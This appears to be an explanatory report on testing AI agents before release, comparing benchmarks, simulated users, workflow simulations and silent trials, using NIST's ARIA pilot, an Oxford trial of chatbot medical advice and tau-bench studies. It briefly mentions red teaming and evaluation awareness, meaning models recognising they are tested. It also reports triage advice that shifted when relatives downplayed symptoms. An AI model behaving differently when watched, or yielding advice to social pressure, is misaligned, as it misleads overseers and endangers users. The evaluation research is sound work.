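# Testing AI agents in simulated workplaces with real users before release

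## What a simulated workplace test is and what a benchmark leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or talking with people. Developers usually judge a new agent by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, scored by a fixed rule, that the system attempts without the people who will later use it. Some organisations also run workflow simulations. In these, practitioners (people who do the job for a living, such as nurses, pilots or claims handlers) or other intended users work with the system in a workplace mock-up where nobody can come to harm. Hospitals and airlines have trained and examined staff in mock-ups of this kind for decades.

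The case for simulating a workplace is that an agent rarely finishes a job alone. Someone has to ask it for the right thing, notice what it has produced and decide whether to act on it. A good answer can go unused if any of these steps fails, and an attentive colleague can stop a bad one. Benchmark scores leave all of this out. A trial at Oxford, described in the next section, measured how much it matters when members of the public ask chatbots for medical advice. But simulations use up practitioners' time, cover few cases and could mislead if people behave differently in them than at work. Settling whether they are worthwhile would take evidence of field performance, meaning how the system and its users do in real work after release or in a live trial.

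### Five steps before release

In an invented example, a hospital wants an agent to draft discharge prescriptions. When a patient is ready to go home, the agent reads the record, lists the medicines and doses the patient should take, and sends an alert with the draft to a nurse with prescribing rights. The nurse checks the draft, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

Six things could go wrong. The agent could draft a wrong dose. The record could lack something the agent needs, such as a kidney test from another hospital. The nurse could approve the draft without reading it. The alert could arrive during handover, when staff are briefing the next shift and nobody is looking at a screen. The agent could respond so slowly that the patient is already waiting to leave. The staff could also stop using the agent after a few weeks.

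The hospital would probably start with a benchmark made up of several hundred past discharges, an agreed correct prescription for each, and a rule for marking the drafts. Developers can repeat it with little effort whenever they change the model, and it is well suited to finding wrong doses. But it includes no nurse and no ward, and the accuracy it measures may not hold up in real use. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that predicted hospital admission from triage notes. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 74% in real use, which they attribute to changing data and the complexity of operations. In another study they cover, AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not) fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on one measurement and from 0.89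 to 0.80 on another. These drops are in the models' own performance and don't account for what clinicians did with the output.

The next kind of test uses simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the customer, patient or colleague. Here the model would play the nurse, asking why the agent left out a painkiller or insisting on a dose that is too high. The hospital could run thousands of these conversations overnight and find out whether the agent gives in under pressure or loses track after ten exchanges. It would learn little about what happens when a nurse is inattentive, because a language model has no other patients to see to and no reason to skim.

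For the workflow simulation, the hospital would set up a mock ward and bring in nurses who do this work every day. The patients would be fictional, and some might be played by patient actors, who are trained to present a scripted illness the same way each time. Phones would ring, and a shift would change halfway through. The organisers would also add seeded errors, which are mistakes planted to see whether people catch them, because the agent's own mistakes may be too rare to turn up in an afternoon. If a draft contains ten times the right dose and the nurse approves it with the chart open on the next screen, that is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong output when the person could have known it was wrong. The organisers can count and time such approvals, and ask the nurse afterwards what happened. They cannot find out how often the hospital's real records have gaps, because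 they wrote the simulated records themselves.

A silent trial can supply that by running the system on live cases while hiding its output from the people doing the work. *STEP* (2026), a paper about software for running such trials in pathology, adds that the model stays frozen throughout and runs in the environment where the hospital intends to use it. On the ward, the agent would draft a prescription for every real discharge, and the hospital would keep the drafts hidden and later compare them with what the staff wrote. The comparison needs care because the staff can be wrong too. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which sets out a similar pathway for AI in drug prescribing, recommends using this stage to check for missing data, delays, shifts in the patient population and patients the model cannot handle.

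Hiding the output also prevents the test from showing how the nurse would react to it. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore holds that a successful silent deployment does not by itself justify switching a system on. Some teams relax the rule that output stays hidden. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at a Singapore hospital did their usual work with real patients and could question the chatbot only after making the decision themselves. The chatbot could not influence that decision, but the researchers could still see what practitioners asked and whether the answers agreed with the senior doctor's advice. This is hardly silent under a strict definition, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that the terms and the reporting vary widely and that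 no formal guidance exists.

The last step is a supervised pilot, in which practitioners use the system on real cases. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* calls for explicit human approval of the agent's actions, limited privileges, and a fallback the hospital has already tested. The pilot is the first step where the hospital can see how real nurses respond to real drafts over weeks, and where an error could send a patient home with the wrong tablets.

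The table gives the earliest step at which the hospital could reasonably expect to find each of the six failures.

| Failure | First step that could reveal it | Why earlier steps would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Benchmark | No earlier step |
| Missing record | Silent trial | Test cases contain only the gaps their designers thought of |
| Nurse approves without reading | Workflow simulation | Benchmarks involve no nurse, and a simulated user has no reason to skim |
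| Alert arrives during handover | Workflow simulation, if it includes a handover | Earlier tests have no shifts |
| Slow response | Silent trial | Test machines do not carry the hospital's daily load |
| Staff stop using it | Supervised pilot | A simulation lasts hours, and a silent trial gives staff nothing to abandon |

Some of these entries are arguable. A benchmark would expose a missing kidney test if its designers happened to delete one, and developers can time responses on any machine, but they do so under the wrong conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes what happened when Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, introduced a language-model tool called AI Consult. Observers following clinicians at work found that a slow system kept many of them from getting feedback in near real time. Testing before deployment had not shown this. Penda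 also had a silent mode, but the observers found the delay without it. In the later comparison, Penda ran that mode for the half of its clinicians who had no access to the tool, to record which alerts they would have received.

The simulated user is not the first part of the test to expose any of the six failures, because the job involves little conversation. An agent that handles customer complaints would produce a different list.

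The order of the steps is not fixed either. The antiarrhythmic paper puts the silent trial before any study of how clinicians use the tool, and the pathology review leans toward the same order. Running the agent silently first shows a hospital which records go missing and when alerts cluster, so it can build those conditions into the mock ward. But if the hospital starts with the simulation, it may find out before connecting anything to live records that its nurses cannot work with the agent at all.

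### When a simulation is worth its cost

A day on the mock ward takes nurses away from a real one. For that to be worthwhile, three conditions have to hold.

First, the simulation must provoke the failures that matter. For example, it can't show whether staff miss alerts during a shift handover unless it includes one. The organisers have to guess which pressures will cause trouble and recreate them, so a simulation that goes well may only mean that they guessed badly.

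Second, test results must predict performance in the field. Researchers call this predictive validity and often report it as a correlation between test scores and field scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Calculating it requires measuring several systems, or several people, in both settings. A hospital that simulates one agent and then releases it has only one pair of scores, which is too few. The hospital can still check whether failures from the mock ward recur on the real one, which is weaker evidence but much easier to collect.

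Third, both people and models must behave in the simulation as they would at work. A nurse who knows that a researcher is watching may read every line of every draft. This is an observer effect, a change in behaviour caused by being watched or studied. The counterpart in models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A later section covers both. The usefulness of the test also depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulation matches the real job, both in how it looks (physical fidelity) and in how it behaves and what it demands of people (functional fidelity). A plain office with realistic interruptions may test the prescribing agent better than a perfect replica of a ward on a quiet day.

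The first and third conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose the agent gets one draft in a hundred wrong. Organisers who plant three errors among twenty drafts will have plenty of errors to count, but the nurses may become suspicious by the second one and check the rest more carefully than they normally would.

### The levels side by side in NIST's pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried several kinds of test on the same applications in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (November 2025) say that five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot discusses a series without giving away later episodes. Meal Planner suggests food that fits a person's diet, and Pathfinder plans trips.

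Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that each of these deliberately simple tasks stands in for a risk that NIST could not or would not test directly. The spoiler scenario represents the release of privileged information, such as details of dangerous biological materials. The meal scenario represents worse service to some groups of people, and the travel scenario represents confident falsehoods. The hope is that people try to extract harmless information in much the same way as they would harmful information.

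Every application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed list of prompts, in effect a very small benchmark. The full list in NIST (2025) has three prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals, seven of them variations on hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for something close to its purpose. The name "field testing" could mislead, because the instructions asked testers to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal, and NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Field Testers* told them they would be working in "simulated real-world conditions". The testers were ordinary users in a simulation, not practitioners doing a job, and they did not have to eat the meals they planned.

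Seven annotators then judged 508 dialogues. In one round of judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. NIST combined the annotators' ratings with the testers' questionnaire answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published example scores for three of the applications. The last column below is a recalculation from NIST's item scores, averaging only the five items that annotators rated at both the fixed-prompt and the field level.

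| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testers | Field testers, five shared items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, since each had a different task. Within a single application, the results clearly differ between test levels. The meal planner looks risky on fixed prompts and fairly safe with people, while the television chatbot shows the opposite pattern, with its score rising from 2.29 on prompts to 4.29 with people. That rise may not mean that human testers caught a danger the prompts had missed.

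The item scores do not support that. On the shared items, the rise shrinks from 2.00 points to about 0.6. The rest comes from measures that were not used with fixed prompts, chiefly the testers' opinions. The testers gave the chatbot 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0.0, the best possible score, on whether it had revealed spoilers. The annotators' score for broken rules fell from 5.00 with fixed prompts to 3.26 with field testers. A developer would want to know that testers found the chatbot unhelpful, as would a hospital worried about staff abandoning a tool, but that is a different finding from the one a reader would infer from the headline number.

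*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the scoring method, offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. The testers may have missed problems that annotators spotted in the fixed-prompt dialogues, the model may cope badly with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. The explanation matters because the reassuring 2.80 from the testers is misleading if they overlooked bad advice, while the alarming 6.30 from the fixed prompts is misleading if those prompts were unrealistic.

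The shared items count somewhat against the first explanation, because trained annotators also gave the field dialogues low scores. The prompts give another reason for doubt. One reads as a complaint that a recipe lacks cheese, which makes sense only as a reply to an earlier recipe. If the test sent that line on its own, a good answer is hard to imagine.

These results are weak evidence. Greenberg and colleagues analyzed 196 annotated sessions, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Spread evenly over three applications and three levels, that would be about 22 sessions for each score. They attribute the meal planner's high scores to small samples, give no measure of uncertainty and decline to rank the models. The scoring rule makes the problem worse, because an application's overall score is the highest of its three levels. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 therefore came from a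 list of eight prompts and did not reflect what happened when people used it.

A larger sample would reduce the noise, and the 2024 plan did expect the first full evaluation to be much bigger, but the scenarios would still be a problem. Someone asking about *Friends* has no deadline, no colleague waiting and little to lose from a wrong answer, so most of the pressures on the hospital ward never arise. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that withholds a plot twist would withhold a dangerous recipe. The pilot did not extend to ordinary use, so there is no field performance to compare the levels against to see which was more accurate. ARIA does show that fixed prompts and human testers can produce quite different results for the same application, and that explaining the difference requires the item scores as well as the totals.

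NIST has since turned to helping others run such tests. In September 2026 it released an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* by Theodore Jensen, Mark Przybocki and colleagues, which it describes as an outline of the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The manual offers guidance on designing an evaluation but does not settle whether the results predict anything. A good score does not amount to approval either, because ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

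### How rarely anyone stages the job

Published simulations of real workplaces are scarce, even in medicine, which already has mock wards. The emergency medicine review by Saleem and colleagues found 20 studies that evaluated AI decision support, and only one used a simulation before the tool went live. Eight of the 20 tested a tool in live or prospective use, seven used only past records, four gathered clinicians' views and two studied a tool after it was introduced (some studies fall into more than one group). Silent trials seem to be much more common in medicine as a whole. *STEP* cites a scoping review that found 75 of them in 16 countries.

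One in 20 is a rough figure. The review covered studies published up to February 2025, and none used a generative language model, so the tools are mostly older risk predictors and not agents. Hospitals may also rehearse with a new system without publishing that they did. Still, the review includes at least one problem that a rehearsal might have caught. An American hospital introduced an alert that interrupted clinicians at discharge when an older patient was at high risk of falling. Researchers learned that the timing of the alert was causing trouble only afterwards, when they interviewed 16 emergency clinicians. The problem is similar to the handover failure on the invented ward.

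The one simulation was small. Fourteen physicians at two Japanese emergency departments worked through written cases with a tool that estimates the risk of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. The tool did well on the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.901. The physicians were generally positive about it but raised concerns about too many alerts, biased diagnosis and disruption to their work, none of which an AUROC measures. Written cases, however, contain no waiting room or competing alarms. The physicians predicted alert fatigue, but nobody observed it, and the review gives no results from live use to test the prediction.

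## Members of the public using chatbots for medical advice

A trial led by the University of Oxford involved far more people than the Japanese simulation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used the same ten medical scenarios to test large language models (LLMs) working alone, simulated users playing the patient, and 1,298 members of the public. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%.

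### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten short accounts, each about someone who falls ill and has to decide whether to get help. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The others involve illnesses ranging from a common cold to gallstones and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Each account also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so readers had to work out what mattered.

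The three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five next steps was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers merged the four lists and marked an answer correct if it included at least one condition from the merged list.

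Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited adults living in the UK, most of them without medical training, through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each participant received £2.25 and worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers kept recruiting until each of the four groups had produced 600 responses.

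### What people achieved with a chatbot

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right next step | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

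The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. The chatbot users succeeded less than 34.5% of the time, so the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly on the next step, where about 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

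The comparison with the control group is the trial's most secure result, because participants were assigned at random and both groups faced the same scenarios under the same rules. The fall from 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for their users is harder to interpret. The marking rule favoured long lists, since wrong guesses were not penalised, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model told to name every relevant condition may well list more. For the next step, only one answer was allowed, and the fall was much smaller, from an average of 56.3% for the models alone to under 44.2% for their users. For Llama 3, this smaller fall was not statistically significant.

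### Where the right answer got lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, averaged over the three models, which is 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had not said where the pains were or how often they came, details that Bean and colleagues note could have pointed to gallstones.

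Another pair of conversations is harder to classify. Two participants given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, prints their messages. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark, quiet room and the other to go to the emergency room. The researchers treat this as inconsistency in the model, but it is also a case of missing information, because only the second participant had written that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o did not ask how the headache started, as a doctor probably would have.

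Some mistakes were clearly the model's. In two conversations, it started with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another, it gave a British user part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Missing symptoms may not explain all of the 26-point loss. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for the relevant conditions, but participants could ask whatever they liked, and some mainly wanted to know what to do. A model that tells someone to call an ambulance without naming an illness has given useful advice, but would be scored as missing the condition.

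The later loss is larger but has received less news coverage. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Some participants may have had little besides the model's tone to judge by. One explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom and used it afterwards to check the model's suggestions.

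Thirty conversations are a small sample for explaining what happened in 1,800. The team released all the conversations, so other researchers can check its interpretation, though this is slow. In a 2026 reanalysis, *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, two raters scored 12 of the conversations using a tool designed to assess doctors' communication skills. They disagreed about why a model had failed to respond, with one interpreting it as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

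### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted this

The researchers also tested whether exam questions or simulated users would have revealed the same problems without recruiting 1,298 people. They added these comparisons after registering their plan for the trial, so the comparisons are more exploratory than the main result.

The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. For each of the three models and ten scenarios, they compared the model's score on the relevant questions with the results of the people who had used that model for that scenario, which gave 30 pairs. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairs and for the next step in 26, which is unsurprising because the exam questions are multiple choice. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated,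 which is more damaging for the benchmark. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Part of that may be noise. There were only six questions on tinnitus, so one wrong answer moved the score by 17 points, and no scenario had more than 40 questions. Three models are also too few to show whether exam scores can rank models by how well they will serve the public. But the 30 pairs do show that exam scores did not reveal which illnesses would cause trouble in this trial.

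The researchers simulated users by instructing GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

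A test that is too generous can still be useful if it is generous by the same amount everywhere, because a developer could subtract the difference. The researchers checked this by calculating regression slopes, the average rise in the human score for each one-point rise in the simulated score. For the next step, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. When simulated users did ten points better on one scenario than on another, people did only two or three points better on average. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

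These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten scenarios per model. The last one has a margin of ±0.51, so the true relationship could be moderate in either direction. The uniformity of the simulated users is a clearer sign that something was wrong. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. A developer who ran a thousand more of these conversations would mostly have seen the same results again.

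The simulated users reproduced part of the problem. Accuracy fell from 94.9% when the models worked alone to 60.7% with simulated users, about half the drop seen with real people. A developer who saw this would have had good reason to worry, but would still have had to guess how much worse people would do and on which illnesses.

### Role-play with nothing at stake

Bean and colleagues argue for moving away from benchmarks and simulations, by which they mean simulated users, towards systematic testing with real users. Their own trial is also a simulation in the wider sense, because the participants were healthy people acting out a written scenario. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, describes a risk "to real users seeking help with their own medical symptoms", but the trial included no such users.

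Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI evaluation at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about an invented illness than about their own. It is hard to say which way this would shift the results. A participant earning £2.25 has much less reason than someone with chest pain to write a careful message or question a doubtful answer. A real patient can also answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when lying down. On the other hand, the participants started with a written description of the important symptoms, which most sick people don't have, and they were not frightened or in pain. The researchers acknowledge that they left out urgency and stress, and they suggest moving to more realistic conditions once models succeed with written scenarios.

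Low motivation could account for much of the gap between the models alone and the people using them, since only the people could lose interest in the task. It is less likely to explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, because both groups received the same small payment and the control group had no more at stake. To explain that result, low motivation would have to harm the performance of chatbot users more than that of people using a search engine. This is possible, since a chatbot depends on what its user types, while a health website lists the symptoms of gallstones even if the reader would not have thought to mention them.

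### Newer models

All three models were from 2024, and OpenAI had phased out the trial's version of GPT-4o by the time the results appeared. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company's current models were much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask follow-up questions. Those claims come from the company's internal data. If they are right, the change should reduce the loss in performance caused by incomplete messages, but it would help less when users get three suggestions and cannot tell which one to believe.

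In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP on the Oxford team responded to the point about old models, saying that studies of newer versions for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) gives this some support. It tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall, although reasoning models had improved at recognising cases that people could treat at home.

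OpenAI's health product has also done badly on written cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 30 scenarios, each written with and without test results and examination findings alongside the symptoms and history. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the product advised waiting 24 to 48 hours before seeking care in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was also far more likely to change when the scenario included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms.

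Some of that failure may come from the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families. It compares exam-style prompts with messages written as a patient might write them, and attributes part of the measured failure to the exam format. The hamburger prompts in NIST's pilot raised the same difficulty, because a bad score could have reflected an unrealistic question.

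None of these newer tests included a human user, so they can help show whether models have become better at triage, the weaker of their two skills in the Oxford trial, but not whether people have become better at getting help from them. A larger trial in China may provide evidence on the second question. According to the registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people each read one of 48 written cases and gave a diagnosis and a level of care. They then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Comparing each person's two answers should show how often people abandon a correct first answer after consulting a chatbot, which the Oxford design could not show. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. These participants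 were also online volunteers reading about somebody else's illness, so the trial would update the Oxford result but would be no closer to real-world use.

### People with symptoms of their own

The nearest thing to a field check is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of a different system. It ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. The 13,917 participants were app users who chose to describe their own symptoms, so they had a personal interest in the answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of an agent built on Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, much as the Oxford participants had. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either standard medical-history questions or questions the model chose.

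The four versions that interviewed users were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that left users in charge. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five entries included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a clinician. The standard questions led to an accurate list 77.51% of the time and the model's own questions 72.07%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

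This supports one part of the Oxford account. People with real symptoms and a real interest in the answer also leave out information the model needs, and follow-up questions from the model can recover some of it. Doctors have long relied on asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final diagnosis.

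The Fitbit study is limited because its accuracy figures depend on participants who saw a clinician and chose to report the diagnosis. Only 1,228 did so, about 9%. They differed little from the other participants in age, sex or type of illness. Accuracy was also similar, at 72.6%, in a separate panel of 1,509 people drawn from the general US population.

A more serious limit is that the study scored the agent's list and did not measure what participants concluded from it. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from people without medical training. The Oxford figures do not support this, since more than half of the drop came after a relevant condition had already appeared in the conversation. An agent could interview a patient perfectly, put gallstones second on a list of five, and still leave the patient convinced they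 had indigestion. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to ask the app's users what they concluded and where they went for care.

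## Simulated customers and colleagues compared with people

The simulated patients in the Oxford trial did much better than the people they stood in for. Developers of customer-service agents depend on simulated users even more, because testing an agent that handles refunds or bookings requires someone to ask for them. In 2026, two research groups had people play the customers in a widely used test of such agents. The agents usually did worse with people, though the size of the gap depended on the task and on who the people were.

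### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets up two invented businesses, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and the airline has 50 tasks. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent cannot see this instruction, so it has to ask the customer for this information.

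In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. However the conversation goes, the agent succeeds only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

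When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. This check is fast and doesn't depend on a marker's opinion, but it misses some failures. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would still score 1, even though it broke the shop's policy.

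Yao and colleagues also introduced a consistency measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Measuring pass^k requires a customer who starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, which is easy to arrange with a language model but impossible with a person.

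### People in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the tasks and the scoring but recruited 451 US adults to play the customers, through Prolific, the website the Oxford team had used. Each person read a τ-bench instruction and acted as the customer it described in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

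They compared people and models on four dimensions of behaviour, using simple counts over the customer's messages.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, variety | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
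| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions, pushback | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | Messages that change course | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

The last dimension is less specific than its name suggests, because the program counted these reactions in every message, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

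The researchers turned the counts into scores by doubling the smaller of the two values, dividing by the sum of both and multiplying by 100, so a perfect match scores 100. For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 100 × (2 × 15.3) ÷ (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. The researchers then averaged these scores to get one figure for each dimension.

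The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores: one for each of the four dimensions, one for how closely the agent's success with the simulated user matches its success with people, and one for how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other in the same way. DeepSeek-V3.1 was furthest behind people on communication style, where it scored 45.1 and they scored 87.4.

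More capable models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

In a conversation about returning an air purifier, the human customer typed a name and postcode without writing a full sentence, got an authentication error, could not say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same questions in full, polite sentences and finished in three turns. In an airline task, when the agent pulled up the wrong booking, the human customer kept repeating that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised for being unsure and asked for help finding the right one.

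The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with customers simulated by most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". If a customer supplies every detail at the start, the agent doesn't have to work out what is missing. If the customer responds to a mistake by politely suggesting something else, the agent gets another chance. The agent succeeded less often with the specially trained models than with people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

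### Success by difficulty and dialect

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o throughout. The first test changed only the model playing the customer, across all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost nine points with the same agent.

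The researchers chose 18 tasks for the human comparison based on how often GPT-4o succeeded when it played both agent and customer. GPT-4o ran each task five times, and the researchers picked three tasks at each of the six levels of success, from none out of five to five out of five. Each participant then attempted four of the 18 tasks.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. Its average with the simulated user on these tasks was 50%, because the researchers had spread the tasks evenly from 0% to 100%. A difference of about five points looks small, but an average can hide large errors in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues therefore calculated a calibration error:

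calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with simulated users at that level, and *wᵢ* is the share of the human conversations at that level. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and Σ means the sum over all levels.

| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Difference | Share × difference |
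|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 6 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 |

The agent's overall success rate is 54% with both simulated and real users, but the calibration error is 12 points. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss this error.

For the American participants, the real figure was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

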